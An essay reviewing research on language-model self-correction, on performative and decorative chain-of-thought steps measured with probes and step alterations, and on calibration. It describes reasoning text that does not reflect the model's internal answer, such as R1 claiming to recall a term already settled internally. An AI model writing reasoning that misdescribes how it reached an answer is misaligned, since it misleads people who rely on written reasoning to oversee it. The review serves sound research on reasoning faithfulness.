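FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43 in between. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set too easy to be useful.

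These problems have known answers, even if the answers are not public. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other manuscripts lack this evidence, and The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports OpenAI's warning that they could contain errors.

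Even if many of the unchecked manuscripts are wrong, it is no longer plausible that a model which began by copying human text can do no better than the people it copied. Voting over human answers can't explain a correct proof of something nobody had proved. A defender of sharpening could say that the base model would have found the same proofs with enough attempts. As Yue and colleagues admit, random typing would also find them eventually, so the claim is only interesting if the number of attempts is realistic. Outside researchers can't test that because OpenAI has not released the model.

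The results are less damaging to Sutton. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that predicting text is enough, and mathematics is the field where he already allowed that a model could have a goal. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to accommodate, because the system has to act, see what happens and change what it does. But he can still say that playing the games doesn't change the model's parameters. Rafiee and Sutton add that people choose the reward in reinforcement learning, so the standard of success comes from outside. They also claim that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an outside signal. High scores don't settle that claim, because they measure how often a model is right, not whether it can tell when it is wrong. When Lean accepts a proof, we know the proof is valid, but not whether the model would have noticed a mistake by itself.

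## Do language models correct their own errors?

Rafiee and Sutton's claim that a language model can't evaluate its own outputs can be tested directly. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it to review its answer and try again, without hinting whether the first answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction and distinguish it from correction with outside feedback, where the model learns, for instance, that its program crashed or that an encyclopaedia gives another date. Outside feedback helps identify the error, so success with it is weaker evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

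### Noticing, locating and repairing

Correcting an error requires noticing that something is wrong, finding the mistake and fixing it. People can often do one of these without the others. A shopper may know that a bill is too high without seeing which item is wrong, and a pupil who can't find the mistake in a long calculation may fix it once a teacher points to the line.

A model's reasoning can contain an error even when its final answer is right. In an example from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It left "hypochlorite" out of the list in its fourth step, but its final answer had all four words in the right order.

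Models can also correct errors that they fail to detect. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku got 148 of them wrong. When Li asked it whether each of these solutions was correct, it flagged only 15 as wrong. When Li instead asked it to check and correct them, it reached the right answer in 43 cases, presumably by solving many of the problems afresh. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 45. The figure of 137 is itself hard to interpret because the test included no correct solutions, so a model that flagged every solution as wrong would have got a perfect score.

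Li also concludes that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), while the other two repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. With so few errors, DeepSeek's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, so this is weak evidence. The idea is still sensible, because a strong model makes few careless slips, so its errors are more likely to be misunderstandings of the problem, which are harder to see on a second reading.

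### Counting gains and losses

Revision can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones:

new accuracy = old accuracy + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong.

An accurate model has more to lose. If a is the old accuracy, f the proportion of wrong answers that revision fixes and s the proportion of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − as.

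Suppose revision fixes 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points and loses 1.5, so it rises to 63.5%. A model that starts at 95% gains 1.5 points and loses 2.85, so it falls to 93.65%. For revision to help at 95% accuracy, the fraction of wrong answers it fixes has to be more than 19 times the fraction of right answers it spoils.

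These figures can also help distinguish checking from simply answering again. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of getting a question right on each attempt, and its second attempt does not depend on the first. The chance that it goes from wrong to right is (1 − p)p, which equals the chance that it goes from right to wrong, p(1 − p). We would therefore expect gains and losses to be about equal if the model did no checking. If the gains are clearly larger, the second attempt was better than the first, either because the model checked its work or because it could use more computation.

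### The early failures

Huang and colleagues had each model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test look plausible, so asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its mathematics answers and explain, its accuracy fell by half a point, compared with 3.5 points with another wording, but none of the three wordings they tried on that model raised its accuracy.

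Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting large improvements had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. But the rule can't lower accuracy, because correct answers are never revised, and it also rewards guessing. If a model is told only that its choice among four options was wrong and picks another at random, it will be right a third of the time.

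Revision had looked effective in other studies because the instructions for the first attempt were poor. One task was to write text that included specified words. With an earlier study's prompts, the model scored 53.0% before revision and 61.1% after. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first request, it scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

The same paper also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate improved on a single answer, but a majority vote over the same number of responses did better. With nine responses to each mathematics problem, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. The benefit of debate seems to have come from having several answers to compare rather than from the criticism.

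Tyen and colleagues investigated which part of self-correction was failing. They collected 2,186 worked solutions like the sorting example and asked five models to identify the first faulty step, if there was one. The best model, GPT-4, was right only 52.87% of the time. People with no special expertise marked the faulty steps for four of the five kinds of task and agreed with one another almost perfectly. When the researchers gave a model the true location of the mistake, its results improved on all five kinds of task. Its main difficulty was therefore finding mistakes. In Li's experiment, hints about the location lowered the repair rate of two of the three models, but those hints were the models' own guesses and may often have been wrong.

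Tyen and colleagues found that models were much more likely to find fault with error-free solutions when asked about each step separately, with written reasoning for each. Each additional check is another chance to reject a sound solution. If a check wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time, a sound solution of 12 steps has only a 0.95¹², or 54%, chance of passing. A later paper, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), reports that models had trouble locating errors in mathematics even when given a correct solution.

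Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024. They found no convincing case, on general tasks, of a model improving its answers when prompted to criticize them itself. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check one name at a time. Outside feedback worked much better, especially from programs that run code or check proofs. Kamoi and colleagues warn that tests of outside feedback also need a fair comparison. If a model can use a search engine only when revising, revision will look useful, although the model might have done as well by searching before it answered.

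### Tasks that are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a wider range of tasks, including logic problems, a collection of hard puzzles called BBEH, expert-level exam questions and three word games.

Their logic problems, known as SAT problems, ask for a choice of true or false for each letter that makes a whole formula true. For example,

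(A or not B) and (B or C) and (not A or not C)

is true if A and B are true and C is false. Finding a solution can take a long search, because 20 letters allow 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. To check a proposed solution, one only has to read through the brackets and see that each contains something true.

The table shows results for these problems and the multiple-choice BBEH puzzles as percentages of all questions. "Gained" answers changed from wrong to right, and "lost" answers changed from right to wrong.

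| Model | SAT: before → after | SAT: gained / lost | BBEH: before → after | BBEH: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 / 2.1 | 27.75 → 26.50 | 8.50 / 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 35.00 → 34.50 | 12.75 / 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 39.00 → 42.75 | 7.00 / 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 42.00 → 47.75 | 15.50 / 9.75 |
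| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 84.00 → 85.07 | 4.00 / 2.93 |

On the BBEH puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 35.00% to 34.50% when it revised its answers. It corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers, gaining 12.75 points, but abandoned more than a third of its right ones, losing 13.25. Gains and losses would also be nearly equal if it had simply answered the questions again. On SAT, the same model corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. Answering again could hardly produce that pattern, so the model must have been distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. Rafiee and Sutton's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement, though it is much closer to the truth for answers that are hard to check.

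To test whether ease of checking explains the difference, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate the 23 kinds of BBEH puzzle. Puzzles rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Puzzles about working out who lives in which house gained 16.2 points on average, while film recommendation lost 4.3. But the relation is loose. Matching brackets, one of the easiest tasks to check, gained only 3.1 points, and the correlation was statistically significant for only three of the five models when each was analyzed separately.

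The instructions may also explain part of the improvement on SAT. The revision request told the model to go through the clauses one by one, which the original request did not. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as voting, so their results don't show that revision is the best use of it. Extra instructions and computation can account for some of the gains, but they don't explain how the models avoided changing right answers to wrong ones unless the models were checking their answers.

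In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. When invited to reconsider its first clue, Haiku changed it 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models all scored slightly higher after revision. The task has no single right clue, so Haiku had little to check its answer against, and the invitation itself seems to have prompted the changes.

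### When the mistake seems to be someone else's

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognize it, or because it could but doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to separate these explanations by planting the same mistake either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, then letting the model continue. One model immediately corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim was planted in its own answer, it stopped there without correcting it.

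Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (success with its own mistake / success with the user's mistake),

where success means reaching the right final answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. A model with that blind spot that recovered from 80% of a user's mistakes would recover from only about 28% of identical mistakes in its own answer. Since the mistakes were the same, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

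Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted mistake, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. The models evidently had an ability to correct themselves that they were not using. But every case in the test contained a mistake, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. In experiments by Kou and colleagues, OLMo-3 wrote the word after a quarter of correct steps.

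The blind spot also matters less for a model's natural mistakes than the 64.5% suggests. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could therefore have caught at least that share of these errors by checking their work, but may have been unable to catch the rest, regardless of who appeared to have made them.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of labels. They planted a false statement in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the cases where the model carried on without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and counted how often it explicitly rejected the statement. In some runs, they also repeated the statement, character for character, as a message from the user, output from a calculator or an entry in a memory store.

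The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 cases in each. In 10 of them, the most effective outside label raised the rejection rate for false statements by 23 to 93 percentage points. All ten increases were statistically significant, though one was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On one set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the 30 false statements in its own reasoning but 28 of them when they came from the user. In the other two combinations, the model was already rejecting most of the false statements.

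Repetition alone does not explain this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the false statement inside the model's own reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B's rate on mathematics rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, while the memory label raised it to 70%. It's less clear that the model was responding to the idea of another speaker. Putting the statement in plain square brackets raised the rate to 33.3%, and replacing the memory label with a nonsense label gave 30%. Chen and colleagues think a model needs a distinct object that it can name and reject, and that a claim inside its own reasoning doesn't give it one. The results with brackets fit this explanation better than the idea that models are harder on other people's mistakes.

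A model can also recover without mentioning the error. Without relabelling, Qwen2.5 72B gave the right final answer in 76.7% of the mathematics cases but explicitly rejected the false statement in only 16.7%. Llama 3.3 70B gave the right final answer in 70.0% and never explicitly rejected the false statement. Relabelling made no significant difference to either model's final answers. Much of the apparent failure to correct errors was therefore a failure to report them, which still matters to anyone who relies on the written reasoning.

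Silent recovery isn't reliable either. In another test, on problems Qwen had previously solved, it gave a false statement planted in its own reasoning as its final answer about 83% of the time. When the same statement was labeled as coming from an outside source, Qwen did so at most 3.3% of the time.

These results also affect how we should read the experiments on revision. For the SAT problems, Stav and colleagues presented the model's earlier answer as a "proposed solution" for a sceptical verifier to examine. This is still intrinsic self-correction, because the model received no new information about whether it was right. But it is closer to the condition in which Tsui's models did well than to the one in which they failed.

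### Training models to look back

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that models copy. People usually publish finished work, so most written answers don't show a mistake being corrected. In five ordinary instruction-training datasets, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. If Tsui is right, models failed to correct themselves partly because they were imitating writing from which people had already removed their mistakes.

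To test this explanation, Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test was mathematical, but over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. The training can't have taught the model much mathematics, so it probably made the model more likely to use what it already knew. The model was still limited by its knowledge, and after training it reached the right answer only 23% of the time on the set of mistakes taken from real model solutions. Giving feedback is a harder skill than responding to an obvious slip, and Kamoi and colleagues found that earlier methods often used more than 100,000 examples to train models to do it.

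Reinforcement learning can train a model on its own mistakes, but the reward needs careful design. If only the second of two attempts is rewarded, the model can score just as well by giving its best answer first and repeating it. SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, therefore adds a bonus when the second attempt is better than the first and a penalty when it is worse. Used carelessly, this bonus would teach a model to make mistakes first and then fix them, so the training also has to keep the first attempt good.

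The training of DeepSeek-R1 does not include a separate second attempt. If the model makes a mistake partway through a response, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training makes the entire response more probable, including the correction. This can teach a model to correct mistakes before it gives its final answer. But the reward is no higher than for a solution that was right from the beginning.

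Reasoning models do much better on planted mistakes. Tsui found that their blind spot was close to zero and sometimes negative, with a negative value meaning that they recovered more often from mistakes in their own reasoning than from the user's. Qwen3 14B recovered from 11.7% of the mistakes in its own answer with its reasoning mode off, 84.3% with the mode on, and 86.8% with the mode off but "Wait" added. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the planted statement in all 57 trials, whatever its label.

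Reviewing a final answer helps these models less, perhaps because they have already corrected the mistakes they can find. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained about a point on each set of BBEH puzzles, where it had little room to improve. For the expert examination questions, Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro after Google withdrew the preview. That model had ample room to improve, since it began with only 34.2% right, but it changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Reviewing its answers to questions that depend on specialist knowledge did little to help it recognize which were wrong.

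None of these experiments used the strongest models of autumn 2026, so their failure rates may be out of date. A difference between tasks where answers are easy to check and tasks where they are hard to check is likely to last longer, because it depends on the task as well as the model.

### Do people need outside feedback too?

People, too, can often correct themselves without help when a task has an easy check. They can put the solution to an equation back into it, or add a column of figures again from the bottom. It is much harder to tell by reflection alone whether an essay is clear, which is why authors rely on editors. Many writers put a draft away for a week so that they can read it as if someone else had written it, which is rather like Chen and colleagues' change of label.

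People also fail to use abilities they have, as the bat-and-ball puzzle shows. Tsui compares the models' blind spot to a human one, the tendency to overlook one's own biases. The two may have different causes, but neither comes simply from a lack of knowledge.

In a study by Tyen and colleagues, people were far better than GPT-4 at finding faulty steps in a model's reasoning. But they were checking a machine's work and had been told to look for mistakes, so the result doesn't show that people are better at correcting themselves. A fair comparison would have people and models revise their own answers to the same problems, and would count how many wrong answers each corrected and how many right answers each made wrong.

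A test of self-correction should also include cases where the model isn't asked to check its work. Huang et al. and Stav et al. decided when their models would revise, so the models didn't have to recognise the need. Tsui's experiment is closer to what rationality requires because the models had to react to a mistake without being told to look for one, and reasoning models often did. But the mistakes were planted, and a model's own mistakes are harder for it to recognise because they come from the same knowledge and habits it uses to check.

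A rational reasoner may still need outside feedback, as a chemist does when she reweighs a sample and trusts the balance over her memory. But she also has to know when to distrust the balance, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested were easily misled. By default, Qwen adopted a false statement from its memory store only 3.3% of the time. With one added sentence instructing it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate was 70%.

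## Does the checking a model writes down affect its answer?

Researchers test this in two main ways. They can read the answer from the network's internal activity before the model writes it, to see how early the model had an answer. They can also alter a step in the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Some questions came from MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts. Others came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning. At many points in each written solution, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, in three ways:

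1. They trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's internal activity up to that point.
2. They cut off the reasoning and made the model choose A, B, C or D immediately.
3. They showed the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer it had reached, if any.

When the probe can identify the model's answer from its internal activity but a reader can't identify it from the text, the model is doing what Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. It is already confident of its answer but goes on writing as if it were still working it out.

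On the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader became accurate only later. On GPQA, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues quantified the difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of a solution. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% and the reader's from 25% to 95%. The probe gains 10 points and the reader 70, which means that much of the text only reveals an answer the model already had. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the rates are equal and the text develops along with the answer.

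For R1, the difference between the probe's rate and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. Forced answers gave similar results. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so by this measure its reasoning was partly performative even on hard questions.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. When Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller models trained on R1's solutions, the probe's accuracy for the smallest model started near chance and rose mostly in the second half of the solution. The small model seems to have needed written steps that the large one did not. A person who knows that 12 × 13 is 156 can likewise write out the multiplication without needing to, if a teacher asks for it.

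One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Reinforcement learning does little to discourage this. If the reward depends mainly on the final answer, text that neither helps nor harms the answer does not lower the reward.

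Most of the text on easy questions does seem to be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, they had to lower the confidence threshold to 80% to keep the same share of the accuracy, and saved 50% of the tokens.

But an answer that a probe can read early is not always final. Another question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1 at first favoured the answer that is correct in Python 2, and after it had gone through the options, the probe's confidence in that answer was 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about a difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Judged by the earlier 90% alone, the remaining text would have seemed performative, but it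 contained the correction.

### Changes of mind

An "aha" moment in the text would be misleading if the model's internal answer never changed. To see how often this happens, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps in R1's MMLU solutions where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or seemed to realise something. In 215 of 522 solutions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The marked steps made up 2.0% of steps in those solutions and 4.5% in the other 307. If all the solutions were equally long, about three quarters of the marked steps would come from the 307 where the probe was less confident.

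This is some evidence that the changes of mind reflect real uncertainty, but it is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. But at a rate of 2.0% per step, a 50-step solution in which the model was confident throughout would still contain one change of mind on average.

It is less clear whether the text or the model's internal answer changes first. Boppana and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in the probe's prediction and checked whether a reconsideration appeared in the text within ten steps. In R1's MMLU solutions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as at other times, as we would expect if the text reflected a change that had already happened. On GPQA they found no such pattern. For GPT-OSS, the text seemed to change before the internal answer, so writing the reconsideration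 may have helped cause the shift. These results varied a great deal with the number of steps and the size of shift the researchers chose, so they don't establish either order.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied sudden reconsiderations on a much larger scale. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. GPT-4o then judged whether each solution contained a real change of strategy, rather than just a word like "wait". Only about 6.3% did.

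In mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of the solutions with a change of strategy and 32.7% of those without one. In crosswords, it was right more often with a change (20.1%) than without (9.6%). Over all three kinds of problem, the figures were 2.57% with a change and 16.44% without. This combined comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a change.

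Even the mathematics result does not show that changing strategy did harm. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the difference in mathematics shrank from about 18 points to about 8. So more than half of it arose because the model changed strategy more often on problems it found hard. The remaining 8 points could have a similar cause, since the model has more reason to try something else when an attempt has already gone wrong. In crosswords, the advantage shrank to about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

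d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that these shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a mechanism for self-correction. Their results do show that a change of strategy is a poor sign that the answer is right, but they can't show what would have happened if the model had carried on as before. The pattern is not peculiar to the small models they trained. When they gave mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, changes of strategy were also rare, and the solutions that contained them were not consistently more accurate. But a prompt to reconsider raised the smallest trained model's accuracy in mathematics by 8.41 points, so reconsidering was not useless to it.

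More recent models reconsider their answers in the text but often fail to adopt the improvements they find. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven of these models 400 rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of words or pictures stands for a phrase ("stand" printed above "I" means "I understand"). The researchers tracked which answers each model was considering, which clues it had used and whether the clues supported the answer. Sometimes a reconsideration led the model to a better combination of answer and clues. The share of these improvements that models then failed to adopt ranged from 7.7% to 60.2%, with the highest rate for Doubao 2.1 Pro (653 of 1,084).

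The reconsiderations still seem to have helped, since every model's final answers were more accurate than the first answers in its reasoning, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. But Guo and colleagues read only the text, so they could not tell whether a model found the right answer by reconsidering or had already found it internally before writing a wrong one.

### Altering a step

To find out whether a written step influences the answer, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed the step. They added or subtracted 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers and left the rest of the wording alone. If a step had no numbers, they deleted it. They then stopped the model straight after the step, asked for its answer and measured the probability of the answer it had originally given. The effect of the step is

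effect = P(original answer, with the step as written) − P(original answer, with the step altered).

A useful check might have no effect by this measure. If the model has already calculated correctly, the check only repeats what the earlier steps established, so altering it may make no difference. A spare key makes no difference either until someone loses the first one. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the effect again after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps. If the model uses the check, the correct figures in it should now help the model to recover its original answer. Their True-Thinking Score is half the sum of the two effects, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

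TTS = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

They ignore the sign because a step that leads the model to a wrong answer still influences it. The probabilities in these two examples are invented:

| | Earlier steps intact: step as written / altered | Effect | Earlier steps altered: step as written / altered | Effect | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.970 / 0.960 | 0.01 | 0.450 / 0.150 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
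| Step B | 0.970 / 0.970 | 0 | 0.152 / 0.150 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Step A looks almost useless when the earlier work is correct, but the model relies on it when that work is wrong. Step B makes practically no difference in either case. Zhao and colleagues call steps like B decorative, and in their main results they count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super, which has 120 billion. Larger models tended to write fewer decorative steps, though not in strict order of size. Most of the decorative steps were ordinary calculations, but some were checks. In one solution, a model calculated the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches and rounded it to 4.14.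 It then wrote "Wait", wrote that it would recompute the number more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

These shares probably exaggerate how much of the reasoning has no effect on the answer, because the score measures only a step's immediate effect. Suppose a model writes "Let me try another method", and the new method reveals a mistake. The sentence contains no numbers, so the researchers delete it and ask for the answer before the model has tried the method. The sentence may score zero even though it led to the correction. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as we would expect if early steps often affect the answer through later ones. They acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step can affect the answer.

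### Leaving steps out

Zhao and colleagues tested the score by ranking the steps in Nemotron3-Super's solutions, removing some of them, and asking the model to answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. The score therefore identifies steps the model doesn't need when it answers. But the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context, so this test doesn't show that it could have reached them without the deleted steps.

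A training experiment comes closer to showing that. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 solutions from which they had removed half the steps. Its solutions to new problems from the same set became a third shorter, from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 66% of 732.) On easier school problems, the trained model wrote a fifth less and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. Some of the text the model used to write was evidently unnecessary for finding the answers, as well as for reading them off.

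### Making a model use its own check

Zhao and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between steps that a model uses and steps that it ignores. They averaged the network's activity over high-scoring steps and subtracted the average for steps with no effect. They could then add the resulting pattern to the activity for any step, a technique called steering. If the pattern reflects whether the model uses a step, adding it should make the model rely on a step that it would otherwise ignore.

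The researchers first took cases in which a small Qwen model gave the right answer despite an altered step. Adding the pattern to that step made the answer wrong in 49.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a random pattern of the same strength. In cases where an altered step had misled the model, subtracting the pattern restored the right answer 69.2% of the time, compared with 30.2% for a random pattern. Both differences were much smaller in a Llama model. Each figure is from whichever layer of the network gave the strongest result, so the effects look larger than they would at a layer chosen in advance.

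Zhao and colleagues altered the early steps of a solution but left a correct check in place, then selected cases in which the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. Adding the pattern to the check corrected the answer in at best about 51% of these cases. Some of these corrections may have come from disturbing the network, since random patterns also corrected many answers in the earlier test. Still, the model did not fail for lack of information, because the correct figures were already in the text. Similarly, Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" helped models correct mistakes they had otherwise left alone.

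### When a check finds nothing wrong

A written check can be real even if it leaves the model's answer unchanged. Most of the work that a competent person checks is already right, so most competent checking changes nothing. To tell whether a model's check was real, we need to know whether the model would have responded if there had been a mistake.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to answer this objection in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used the network's internal activity to estimate the probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each of 1,704 steps from 314 solutions. The model's commitment to its answer never changed at any step. They argue that if the model had really been checking, it would have revised its answer at least occasionally.

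The way they selected the steps makes this result almost inevitable. They included a step only if the probability of the correct answer changed by less than 0.02 from the step before. The average probability was 0.851, and Li and colleagues count the model as committed as long as this probability stays above 0.3. Each solution has about five of these steps, so even if every one lowered the probability by the maximum, the total fall would be only about 0.11. Any check that led the model to abandon its answer would have changed the probability by much more, so it would have been excluded from the 1,704 steps.

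They also report that the probability changed by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of the steps. The selection did not guarantee this result, but we can't learn much from it, because a model that is already nearly certain has little room to become more confident when a check confirms its answer.

A further experiment by Li and colleagues is more useful because it alters the text. In 1,733 solutions, they replaced the words of one such step with words from a solution to another problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Replacing a different step in the same solution lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The selected steps therefore mattered less than the others, but even replacing the others had a small effect, which suggests that these models rarely depended on any single step. Replacing a check that had only confirmed a right answer would also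 have little effect on accuracy.

The True-Thinking Score is less open to the objection, because half of it measures what happens when the earlier work is wrong. If a correct check still doesn't affect the model's answer in that case, the check wasn't protecting the model from the mistake. But in these experiments the model had written the check before the researchers altered the earlier steps, so they show only whether the model uses an existing check. If the model had found the mistake itself, it might have written a different check. In the octagon example, the text after "Wait" might have been different if the model's first figure had been 5.142.

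The best test is therefore to plant a mistake and let the model continue in its own words, as Kou and colleagues and Tsui did. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about three times as often after a planted error as after a correct step, and reasoning models usually went on to reach the right answer. So these models respond to mistakes, at least fairly obvious ones, and some of their checks on correct work are probably real even though they change nothing. The objection is weaker in the cases where Zhao and colleagues left a correct check in the text and the model still gave a wrong answer. Because they selected those cases, we know that this sometimes happens but not how often.

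Even a real check can waste effort. A sensible person checks more carefully when there is more reason for doubt, and R1 does this to some extent, since it reconsiders about twice as often when the probe is less confident. It is harder to justify going through four options three times for an answer that was never in doubt. R1 also wrote that it needed to recall a term when the probe could already predict its answer. That statement could misdescribe what was happening inside the model even if every later check was real.

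## Can a language model monitor its own states?

If DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about needing to recall a term, the mistake did no harm. But a system that can't tell whether it is sure of an answer has no basis for choosing which answers to recheck. If it rechecks everything, it may abandon right answers along with wrong ones, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on hard puzzles, and it will correct its errors only by chance.

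### Knowing how likely an answer is to be right

Calibration is agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To score a model on a whole test, researchers commonly group its answers by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|).

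Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence, and 70% of those are right. It gives the other half with 60% confidence, and 60% of those are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points.

Perfect calibration doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Two models might each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. The first is 80% confident in every answer. The second is 95% confident in 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% confident in the other 200, of which 40 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If each rechecks 200 answers, the second can choose its low-confidence answers, which include 160 of its 200 mistakes, while the first has to choose at random and will recheck about 40 of its mistakes.

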